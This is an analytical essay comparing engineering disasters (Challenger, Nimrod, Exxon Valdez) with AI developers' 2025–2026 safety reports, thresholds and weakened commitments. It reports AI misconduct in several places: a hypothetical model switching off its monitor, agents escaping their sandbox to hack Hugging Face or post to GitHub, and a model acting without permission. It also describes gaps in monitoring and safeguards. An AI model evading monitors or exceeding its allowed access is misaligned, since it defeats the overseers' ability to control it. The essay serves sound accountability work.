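On January 27, 1986, the temperature forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was about 26°F. On a conference call, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the joints below 53°F, the coldest temperature they had flight data for. Participants later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that a senior Marshall official had said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. One of them told the vice president of engineering,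 Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation.

Lund later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Before earlier flights, Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready. Nobody could have met the new standard that evening. Feynman noted at the hearing that five of the seals held during the next day's launch, so even that launch would not have proved Thiokol unready.

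### Did the managers know better?

The commission's report seemed to describe what sociologists call *amoral calculators*, managers who know about a danger and accept it to keep to the schedule. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Vaughan recalls that she took up the case as an example of misconduct. Thirteen months in, she found that the three actions she had chosen to study as rule violations had followed NASA's rules. A launch constraint required an extra review before a flight, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception made after that review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked Feynman, appeared on engineers' charts for parts all over the shuttle.

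She also found that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written the earlier assessments that called the damage acceptable. Launch after launch, engineers and managers treated new damage as a possible danger, analyzed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. Each safe return then became a precedent for the next decision.

Following the rules doesn't prove sincerity, because a cynical manager would also keep the paperwork in order. Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds Vaughan's account mostly persuasive but objects that this part of it "tends to assume what needs to be proven". He adds that Vaughan had limited access to events at Thiokol, and that its engineers took the very unusual step of opposing a launch even though they lacked hard data. They may have been more worried beforehand than the records suggest.

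Vaughan also plays down at least one warning. Leon Ray, at Marshall, wrote in 1977 that making "no change" to the design was unacceptable, and she faults the commission for reporting that he had called the design itself unacceptable. But the commission's chapter on the seals quotes his words correctly. Ray also drafted the 1979 memo, which called Thiokol's defense of the joint "completely unacceptable".

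Both accounts predict a launch with its paperwork in order, so telling them apart requires other evidence. A calculating manager has two estimates of the risk, a private one and a lower one for the report. Private notes, or a refusal to let his own family fly, could expose the difference. The German banks, by comparison, forecast defaults well when nothing depended on the forecast. No one has found a separate private estimate for the O-rings.

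Another clue is who received the bad news. Marshall's shuttle manager, Stanley Reinartz, told the commission he had decided not to pass Thiokol's concern up to the next level, so the officials who approved the launch never heard about it. He may have been hiding a problem, or he may have thought his team had settled it.

NASA's treatment of other faults favors Vaughan's account. In *System Effects*, Vaughan writes that NASA always stopped flights to fix problems it saw as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. Managers who cared only about the schedule would not have stopped those flights.

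Vaughan's account fits the years of gradual acceptance better than it fits the evening before the launch, when people who had received a warning kept it from their superiors. The two explanations can also be true of the same person. One booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachute problems than on the joints, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea. He said eroding O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences". He probably believed the rings were safe, but financial concerns had influenced which problems he worried about.

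NASA repeated the pattern with different managers. Insulating foam had long been striking the shuttle, and staff became more comfortable with the strikes after each safe landing, until a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. This repeat counts against blaming Challenger on a few bad managers, since NASA had moved or retired those responsible by then. But the Columbia case isn't fully independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she worked for the board that investigated the accident.

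### An aircraft that everyone assumed was safe

On September 2, 2006, a British military plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the plane with no fire suppression. A safety case finished 18 months earlier should have caught the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led an inquiry into the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

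The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared the safety case with the Ministry of Defence's project team. The defense company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, according to a summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to inquiry findings quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave (2017) says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody who flew or maintained the planes at their home base took part, and that few there knew the document existed.

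BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the inquiry's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. One of the hazards it had not properly resolved killed the crew. The customer still accepted the work as complete, during a PowerPoint session, according to Haddon-Cave.

Reviewers passed the Nimrod's safety case partly because everyone already believed its conclusion. The aircraft had flown for 30 years, so people assumed that it was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as paperwork. Someone who starts from that belief sees an open hazard as an unfinished form. Auditors of military safety cases also tended to check whether staff had followed the process, and they seldom checked whether the argument was good. Anthropic's yearly outside review, which covers procedural compliance, could miss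 a bad argument in the same way.

In November 2004, while the work was still going on, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that this should have been a "wake up call". The long record of safe flights made such events easier to dismiss. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes the inquiry's point that anyone judging Challenger by past incidents alone could have called it safe the day before it was lost.

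Sincere belief explains only part of the Nimrod case. The inquiry called the production of the safety case a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism", and it found that BAE Systems had given the ministry and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the job was done. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but he wants to rename them "risk cases" so that their writers look for ways the aircraft could fail instead of assembling reasons to call it safe.

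### What result would have changed the decision?

In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017), safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander describe safety work that gives people unfounded assurance. Such work is *probatively blind* if it raises confidence but could not have revealed a problem.

Suppose half of Larkfield's safeguards are sound and half are faulty. A committee reads the paperwork and approves 95% of the sound ones and 95% of the faulty ones. An approved safeguard still has a 50% chance of being sound, but the executives are now more confident in it. Suppose instead that testers attack the safeguards, and 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the faulty ones survive. A surviving safeguard then has an 82% chance of being sound (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2)).

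On the eve of the Challenger launch, managers made a blind comparison of this sort by looking only at the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage. They saw damage at 53°F and at 75°F, and no obvious pattern in between. But nobody can tell whether cold makes damage more common without also looking at the undamaged flights. The commission later included those and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the main joints, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

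If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because the commission chose the temperature cutoff after seeing the data. Even so, NASA and Thiokol already had enough data to see the danger.

Larkfield could test its own safety work by asking, before each piece begins, what result would change the decision. An answer such as "we will delay the release if testers get past the filter within ten hours" is a real test only if the testers are good enough to get past a weak filter in that time and Larkfield is willing to delay.

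The Nimrod safety case failed on the second count, since it listed the fatal hazard and the customer accepted the document anyway. Mulloy's launch constraint has the same weakness, because it is hard to say what result would have stopped a launch. He explained that the constraint required managers to check whether recent damage was within their experience, but each flight that came back with worse damage widened that experience. On the evening before the final launch, Thiokol's engineers objected that the cold was outside all their experience, and the shuttle flew anyway.

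A safety committee that has never stopped a release may still be able to spot faults, because every release may have deserved approval. Larkfield could check by secretly including a safeguard with a known fault among those the committee reviews. Activities that fail such a test may still be worth doing, for example to train staff or meet a legal duty, but Larkfield shouldn't count them as evidence that its models are safe.

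*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) dismisses much auditing and documentation of AI models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". This is too sweeping, because a dangerous-capability test with a cutoff chosen beforehand can change a decision, though a summary written after executives have set the launch date probably can't.

### Plans for disasters that nobody knows how to handle

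In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied disaster plans that can't be tested because people don't know what success would look like. He called these plans *fantasy documents*. They do little to guide a response, but they persuade regulators, the public and sometimes their own writers that the danger is under control.

One of his examples is the oil industry's spill plan for Prince William Sound in Alaska. Alyeska, the consortium that runs the Alaska pipeline, had planned for a spill of 200,000 barrels. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there and spilled roughly 260,000. Alyeska's response barge was out of service, and its equipment reached the ship many hours later than planned. Crews recovered only a small fraction of the oil.

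A ready barge would have helped, but the plan would still have been unrealistic, because nobody had shown that crews could recover most of the oil from so large a spill at sea. Clarke argues that planners make such plans seem plausible by likening an unfamiliar disaster to one they can handle. Here, they treated a huge spill as a larger version of the small spills that crews knew how to clean up.

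AI developers also plan for situations they have not yet faced, since a capability threshold usually describes an ability that no model had when the developer set the threshold. Suppose Larkfield promises in its safety framework that once a model can do AI research unaided, it will "verify that it is not deceiving us" before using it. Larkfield has no method for this and, like the oil planners, makes the mistake of hoping that what it uses now, interviews and tests for today's models, will work on a far more capable one.

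An honest first draft would state that the method does not exist, what evidence Larkfield would accept, who is working on the problem, and what happens if the model is ready before the method. The last point matters most. If Larkfield commits to not using the model until it has a method, it has a reason to develop one. If development can continue on the strength of the promise alone, Larkfield is treating the promise as a safeguard, even though nobody has built one.

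Drills help separate the parts of a plan that can be rehearsed from the parts that can't. Alyeska could have discovered its missing barge with a surprise exercise, but no exercise could have shown that crews would recover 200,000 barrels. Larkfield can rehearse shutting down a model's access and time how long it takes. It should report as unknown whatever it cannot rehearse.

OpenAI openly acknowledges that it doesn't yet have full safety cases, and Evan Hubinger openly acknowledges that Anthropic lacks a plan for AI far more capable than people. Such candor keeps a plan from being a fantasy document, but it doesn't make the plan work. An honest draft can also become a fantasy document with its text unchanged, if models come close to the threshold and the developer starts relying on a method that still doesn't exist.

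### Are AI developers drifting in the same way?

Barkett and colleagues argue that organizations building AI face the same pressures that preceded the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They name four mechanisms: pressure to produce, the habit of treating past success as proof of safety, structural secrecy, and the weakening of independent oversight. An organization can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens inside those processes.

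The argument about past success most closely resembles the O-ring history. When a model passes its tests and then causes no visible harm, its developer takes this as evidence that both the model and the tests are good, and uses that as the baseline for the next, more capable model. Suppose a model at Larkfield tries to switch off its monitor once during testing. Engineers trace this to a badly worded instruction and release the model, and nothing goes wrong. When the next model tries it five times, someone notes that the behavior is already known.

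Barkett and colleagues also think the burden of proof has shifted to people who want to delay a release. They see little outside the companies that would correct this, because developers write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests, and the expertise needed to check them builds up inside the same companies.

They acknowledge that they cannot prove this. One would also expect the resignations and rewritten safety frameworks from companies learning under difficult conditions.

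The choice of cases also limits the argument. Barkett and colleagues picked three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. They cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, including aviation, healthcare and rail, which makes it more likely that AI developers have them too. But if almost every organization drifts, signs of drift are little help in predicting which ones will have a disaster.

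Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. NASA tracked 60,000 shuttle parts and put more than 700 in the same danger category as the boosters, and readers now know which of those to worry about. But hindsight isn't the whole explanation, because the 0.171 inches of damage exceeded NASA's limit at the time and the engineers objected before the launch. A fairer test of the theory would be to give judges the records of several programs, without the outcomes, and ask them to pick out the ones that failed.

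No leading AI developer is much more than a decade old, so these companies have less experience than NASA, which drifted despite mature procedures, or Boeing, which had worked on the 737 for five decades. But they have also had less time to get used to danger, and Barkett and colleagues accept that AI developers think about their risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. That awareness may protect them less than it seems to, since NASA's engineers also knew about the burned O-rings and came to accept the damage by studying it.

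A young industry also has few settled norms to deviate from, so whatever companies currently do can become the standard. An engineer could measure a burned ring in thousandths of an inch and compare it with a limit, but AI developers often have no such limit and may not know whether a model's odd behavior is a fault.

Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing successive versions of developers' safety frameworks to see how their promises have changed. Changes that follow new safety findings would point to learning, while changes that follow a competitor's move would point to normalization. Anyone could attempt this with public documents, but the timing will often be ambiguous because rival releases and new safety findings arrive so close together. Whether a change loosens or tightens a framework doesn't settle the question either, since a developer may have good reason to drop a test that never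 worked. A reader would need to know what the developer learned about the test before dropping it.

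## Do AI developers' published safety reports support their claims?

Outsiders can rarely inspect an AI developer's safeguards, but they can check whether the conclusions in its safety report follow from the results. In many system cards from 2025, the conclusions didn't follow. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test scores and concluded that a model didn't need stronger safeguards, but they usually didn't explain how the scores led to that conclusion or what score would have changed it.

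### Two conclusions from 2025

OpenAI gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting to assess whether it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, which would cross the company's "High" capability threshold. The model scored so high on the first test that OpenAI described it as "reaching saturation", meaning that scores were getting too close to the top to tell strong models apart. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of the threshold but had not crossed it.

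These results suggest that o3 had crossed the "High" threshold. OpenAI may have had a good reason to think otherwise. For example, answering questions about laboratory work could be much easier than guiding a beginner through it. But OpenAI didn't give a reason, so readers couldn't tell whether any score on these four tests would have counted as "High".

In the hacking section of its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic similarly concluded that it had ruled out dangerous ability without explaining what results would have led it to decide otherwise. It named two kinds of exercise as its key indicators of catastrophic risk, and Opus 4 improved on the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 in both. In the first, Opus 4 solved two of four network break-ins, while Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. The second used three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already passed. Anthropic gave no score for Opus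 4 on these, writing only that it had done "generally" better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three.

A conclusion can be right even if the developer doesn't fully explain it. Google DeepMind didn't say what results would change its conclusion about its models' hacking ability, but the models' scores were low enough to make that conclusion plausible. Its case on biological weapons was harder to judge because it published only six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and no human scores to compare them with. Developers have to withhold some details that could help someone build a weapon, but the score at which a company would start to worry is not much use to an attacker.

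### Weak tests make a model look safer

Even a well-argued conclusion about a model's safety can be wrong if the test scores understate what the model can do. Poor testing can cause this problem, called *under-elicitation*, for example when testers withhold a tool the model needs or let it give up too early. Unless answers have leaked into the training data, poor testing can only lower a score, so this error nearly always makes a model look less dangerous than it is.

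Several comparisons available by 2025 showed how large the error can be. When Anthropic tested two models on some of the AI research tasks in the RE-Bench benchmark, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 and its predecessor 0.21. METR had already measured the predecessor at 0.51 on the same tasks, so changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model. Outside researchers also repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion was still right, because the model wasn't capable of dangerous hacking, but its tests had not been good enough to support that conclusion.

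Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, giving the model one attempt at each task. It later corrected the score to about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts.

Extra attempts can matter this much because small chances accumulate. A model with a 15% chance of solving a task on each try has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent tries (1 − 0.85⁸). If it fails for the same reason every time, extra tries don't help. They also help only a person who can recognize success. A hacker can tell when a break-in has worked, but a novice with eight recipes for a poison may not know which one is right. A developer should therefore base the number of attempts it allows on who would misuse the ability and how.

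Critics chose these cases because they were bad, so they don't show how much developers underestimate their models on average. Testing also seems to have improved at the leading companies. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with testing versions of their models that don't refuse harmful requests and giving those versions extra tools.

### Results with and without safeguards

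A model's danger depends on what it can do and on how well its safeguards stop people from using that ability. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies reported tests of only one of these. OpenAI covered both for its o1 model. Anthropic reported what "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 could do, but not how well the finished models' safeguards worked. Google did the reverse for Gemini 1.5.

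Bowen and colleagues tested four models to show why evaluations need to measure both dangerous knowledge and compliance with harmful requests. They first asked questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% correctly. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of these requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A report on chemistry knowledge alone would have made the two models look equally dangerous.

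Companies that let anyone download their models reported the least. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" for malicious users of Llama 3.1, without giving details. Alibaba published only basic tests of Qwen-2.5 with its safeguards on, and DeepSeek published no safety tests of R1 at all. People who download a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so testing these models without safeguards would have been the most useful. These findings are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones described here.

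### Risk reports and system cards in 2026

Anthropic has since begun to publish arguments as well as scores. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR. In February 2026 it published its first full Risk Report, which covered several kinds of catastrophe.

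Readers could now see the evidence behind a conclusion, and sometimes there was very little. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of independent work. For its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Those employees knew the model well, but even if they had been a random sample and had all agreed, as many as one in six of their colleagues might have disagreed. Anthropic conceded the same month that ruling out this capability threshold took judgments "more subjective than we would like".

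Another kind of argument relies on an earlier report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes overall that the model is no more capable than the company's strongest existing one. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it described the model's rate of misaligned behavior as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Such comparisons save a lot of work, and they are reasonable as long as the earlier assessment was right. Any mistake in that assessment is repeated in every later report that relies on it.

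A developer can't use this shortcut for a model more capable than any before it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes one model that "advances the frontier" and comes in two versions. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards to stop it from doing certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. In 2025 developers mostly argued that their models weren't capable of serious harm. When a company instead argues that safeguards will contain a capable model, a mistake about the safeguards matters much more.

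According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report, on August 14, that it had mistakenly left off the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A software flag intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no alerts.

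Anthropic then had one of its models search everything the contractors had typed. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. Whether this is right depends partly on how many harmful conversations the search missed.

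The February report rated the risk from biological and chemical weapons as "very low" while the filters were still off. Anthropic now says the rating should have been "low", because the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". On the available evidence, the overstatement was an honest mistake. Anthropic took eleven months to find the gap, and says it now thinks other, similar problems are more likely to exist.

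The August report also corrects the main fault of the 2025 system cards, at least for one threshold. Anthropic tests whether models can diagnose technical problems its researchers have faced. It estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%, and its best internal model scored 62.8%. Outsiders now have a specific threshold they can dispute.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long, critical blog post, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is grateful for how much Anthropic disclosed, including that one filter in its monitoring of internal AI agents cuts false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases throws out most of the genuine problems. But he finds several of the safety arguments weaker than he expected. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely. Mowshowitz objects that this offers little protection against a ninth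 that isn't on the list. He also doubts that the company would notice a misbehaving model, since it had overlooked 141,006 test runs in which models had unintended access to the internet.

The other developers' reports from 2026 have different weaknesses. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI announces the "associated safeguards" in the introduction to its safety report, but acknowledges on page 29 that they may not appear to meet its framework's standard for guarding against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that this standard applied only to models that can also work alone for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

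The same month, Google updated its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new safety tests after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told Gallagher's organization that the tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that Google had done further tests and found the model safe to launch. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card, a week later. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. She alleges that the two companies evaded their rules, and no independent body exists to settle whether they did.

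No company had run a *human uplift trial* on the flagship models that the Future of Life Institute examined. In such a trial, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. OpenAI's biology tests lacked this comparison. The institute's reviewers also noted that Meta hadn't tested for manipulation and that xAI had published no data on AI research ability. They gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese developer Z.ai failing grades for risk assessment because there was so little to assess.

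### Two attempts to grade the developers

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They took the criteria largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may"). The median total was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing treatment of every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other. None of the 12 frameworks promised not to interfere with outside testers' reports.

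The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 covers nine companies and draws on more kinds of evidence, including research papers, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that each expert could weight freely. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

| Company | Safety framework, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
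| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | No published framework | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba | No published framework | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | No published framework | 0.47 (F) |

The low grades partly reflect the graders' standards. Stelling and colleagues chose a benchmark that no AI company yet meets. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models openly. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their grades, but it also depends on what the graders count. Meta finished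 just ahead of Google DeepMind in one exercise and well behind it in the other. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their focus on firm wording, which excludes a company's research and system cards.

Both exercises measure disclosure better than readiness. If Larkfield publishes a detailed promise to test its safeguards every month and never tests them, it will score higher than a rival that tests every week and publishes nothing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that a company can earn points for setting a capability threshold that is far too high. The Future of Life Institute writes that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

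Anthropic's missing filters show how much a grader can overlook. When Stelling and colleagues published their scores, Anthropic scored highest of the 12 companies for its treatment of risk, though the filters had been off on the contractors' platforms for about seven months. The graders were scoring a document, and Anthropic itself didn't know about the gap, so they hadn't been careless. Its rivals may have had worse gaps that remain undiscovered, so the episode doesn't show that Anthropic deserved a lower rank.

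### Commitments that became weaker

These ratings measure written commitments best, and several of those commitments have weakened. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain situations, but by August it wrote that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, then replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". It also added a provision letting it consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues warn that if every company measures itself against the others, standards could fall across the industry without anyone deciding to lower them.

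AI developers have retreated most from their promises to pause development. As GovAI explains, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

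Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, defended the change. Gallagher quotes him as writing that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because acknowledging those capabilities could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to this pressure, but his account suggests that AI developers feel the same pressure as the German banks did.

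A weaker promise could therefore produce a more honest report, because a company may be more willing to call its model dangerous if it doesn't have to stop work as a result. But the finding then has less effect on what the company does. A company can also narrow its threshold for danger, which can let it avoid both the finding and the obligation to act. In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" people seeking to make them, while the new one requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August the company reported that its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold.

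Anthropic said it changed the wording to follow the real danger more closely. The new wording may do that, since a model that helps somewhat is less alarming than one that replaces a rare expert. Anthropic also published the change, so readers could compare the two versions. But when a company changes a threshold as its models approach it, readers can't easily tell whether the company has learned something or avoided an inconvenient result. Mowshowitz now expects leading developers to change any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and to act cautiously with a model that seems dangerous even if it crosses none. If he is right, outsiders can learn little from the thresholds about what a company will do.

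### Does honesty get punished?

Anthropic's October 2024 list of its own lapses included two besides the late tests and the missing techniques. It had replaced one test without updating its policy, and some tests weren't designed to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic responded in part by loosening the rules, doubling the interval between tests from three months to six on the grounds that rushed tests were worse. The August 2026 report goes much further. Besides the missing filters, it covers an occasion when AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring, and repeated training on data the company had meant to exclude. Anthropic also had its Mythos 5 model review part of the draft using internal documents. The review called one passage "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published that criticism and said it was fair.

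The press tends to put such admissions in the headline. In February, Anthropic reported that two models had given small amounts of help with chemical weapons and other crimes in certain tests. Axios covered the report under the headline *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). The Next Web led with the missing bioweapon filters but also explained that Anthropic had found no clear misuse. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, hosts a monitor that collects news of AI incidents. Its automated system labeled coverage of the August report as an incident or hazard in *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). Ranking developers by their entries in such a database could discourage disclosure, as can happen when a hospital rewards units for reporting few medication errors.

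Candid companies have so far fared better in the ratings. Anthropic came first in both, and the Future of Life Institute praised its transparency. The institute's reviewers also credited Alibaba for disclosing how often its models misbehave and for properly handling an incident in which one acted without permission. But the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before Anthropic's largest admission. We also don't know how candor affects a company's customers, investors or legal risk. Among companies with faulty financial accounts, those that had admitted to weak controls were more likely to face penalties.

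The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The rivals may have better safeguards, may have looked less hard for flaws, or may have been deterred from publishing by the headlines.

### Do companies exaggerate the danger instead?

Some critics think AI developers instead exaggerate how dangerous their models are, because a warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it. When Anthropic reported that its Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, the report alarmed governments and presumably impressed customers.

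The retests from 2025 count against this objection, at least for the tests that decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. In the known cases, outsiders found that models could do more than their developers had reported. A company can also exaggerate selectively. It gains from a high score in programming but from a low one in weapons research, where a high score can oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. Some alarming claims are easy to check, though forecasts that AI will escape human control are much harder. Software makers can confirm whether a reported flaw exists, and few people could dismiss AI hacking as hype after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

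In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West argued in April 2025 that developers use talk of an arms race and of "existential" risk to justify rapid adoption of AI, including by the military, under looser standards than older technologies had to meet. They compare AI with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper risk limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that society, not engineers, should decide how much risk to accept. AI developers mostly set their own limits and describe them in words such as "severe". Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 frameworks below 25% for how well they define the risk a company would accept.

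This argument is more convincing about standards than about motives. Many of the people who warn about extreme risks have no AI product to sell, including the academics who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute. But Khlaaf and Myers West are right that dire warnings can coexist with lax safety.

Larkfield could exaggerate both its model's capabilities and the effectiveness of its safeguards. If it reports that the model can fulfill 40% of harmful requests and that its safeguards stop 99% of those, readers would expect four out of 1,000 harmful requests to succeed. But if the model can fulfill only 20% and the safeguards stop only 90% of those, 20 would succeed. Larkfield would have understated the harm by a factor of five, despite doubling the model's reported capability. Evidence that a company exaggerates its models' capabilities is therefore no reason to trust what it reports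 about its safeguards.

Exaggeration also makes true warnings less useful. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) analyzes two competing developers, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A developer that fears losing its place in the race requires too much evidence before it acts, so even compelling evidence doesn't lead the two to act together. If one discloses only the most frightening part of its evidence, the other has reason to suspect a trick to slow it down.

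A simple calculation, separate from the paper's own model, shows how much false alarms can weaken a warning. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance of serious danger, and that Larkfield would certainly warn of a real one. If Larkfield would also warn 5% of the time when there is no danger, its warning should raise the rival's estimate to 69%. If it would do so 50% of the time, the warning should raise the estimate to only 18%.

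Recent calls for restraint are open to this suspicion. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if their well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped at the same time. A company's admission of its own failure is easier to believe because it hurts the company. The paper finds that warnings are most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. Anthropic says it disclosed its missing filters partly so that other developers would look for the same gap, which they can do in their own systems without trusting Anthropic.

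## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about stated safeguards?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Over about two and a half days, they ran their own code on dozens of its servers. The attack tested safeguards that outsiders can rarely inspect, and OpenAI, outside researchers and the state of California have since published accounts of it.

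### What OpenAI said about isolation and monitoring

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI turns off some of its safeguards for this test to measure the most a model can do. It relied instead on a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from everything else. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment", with network access limited to installing software. According to KQED, the company had disclosed a day earlier that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

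In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. One of its headings still states that tests like ExploitGym "were conducted in a secure environment". That fairly describes how the environment was designed, but not how it performed.

These descriptions date from after the attack, so they are better evidence of what OpenAI's staff believed than of what the company had promised. Fortune (2026) reported an earlier statement from February, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had no robust way to test whether a model can work alone for long periods. This gap was important because an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent was behind most of the July attack.

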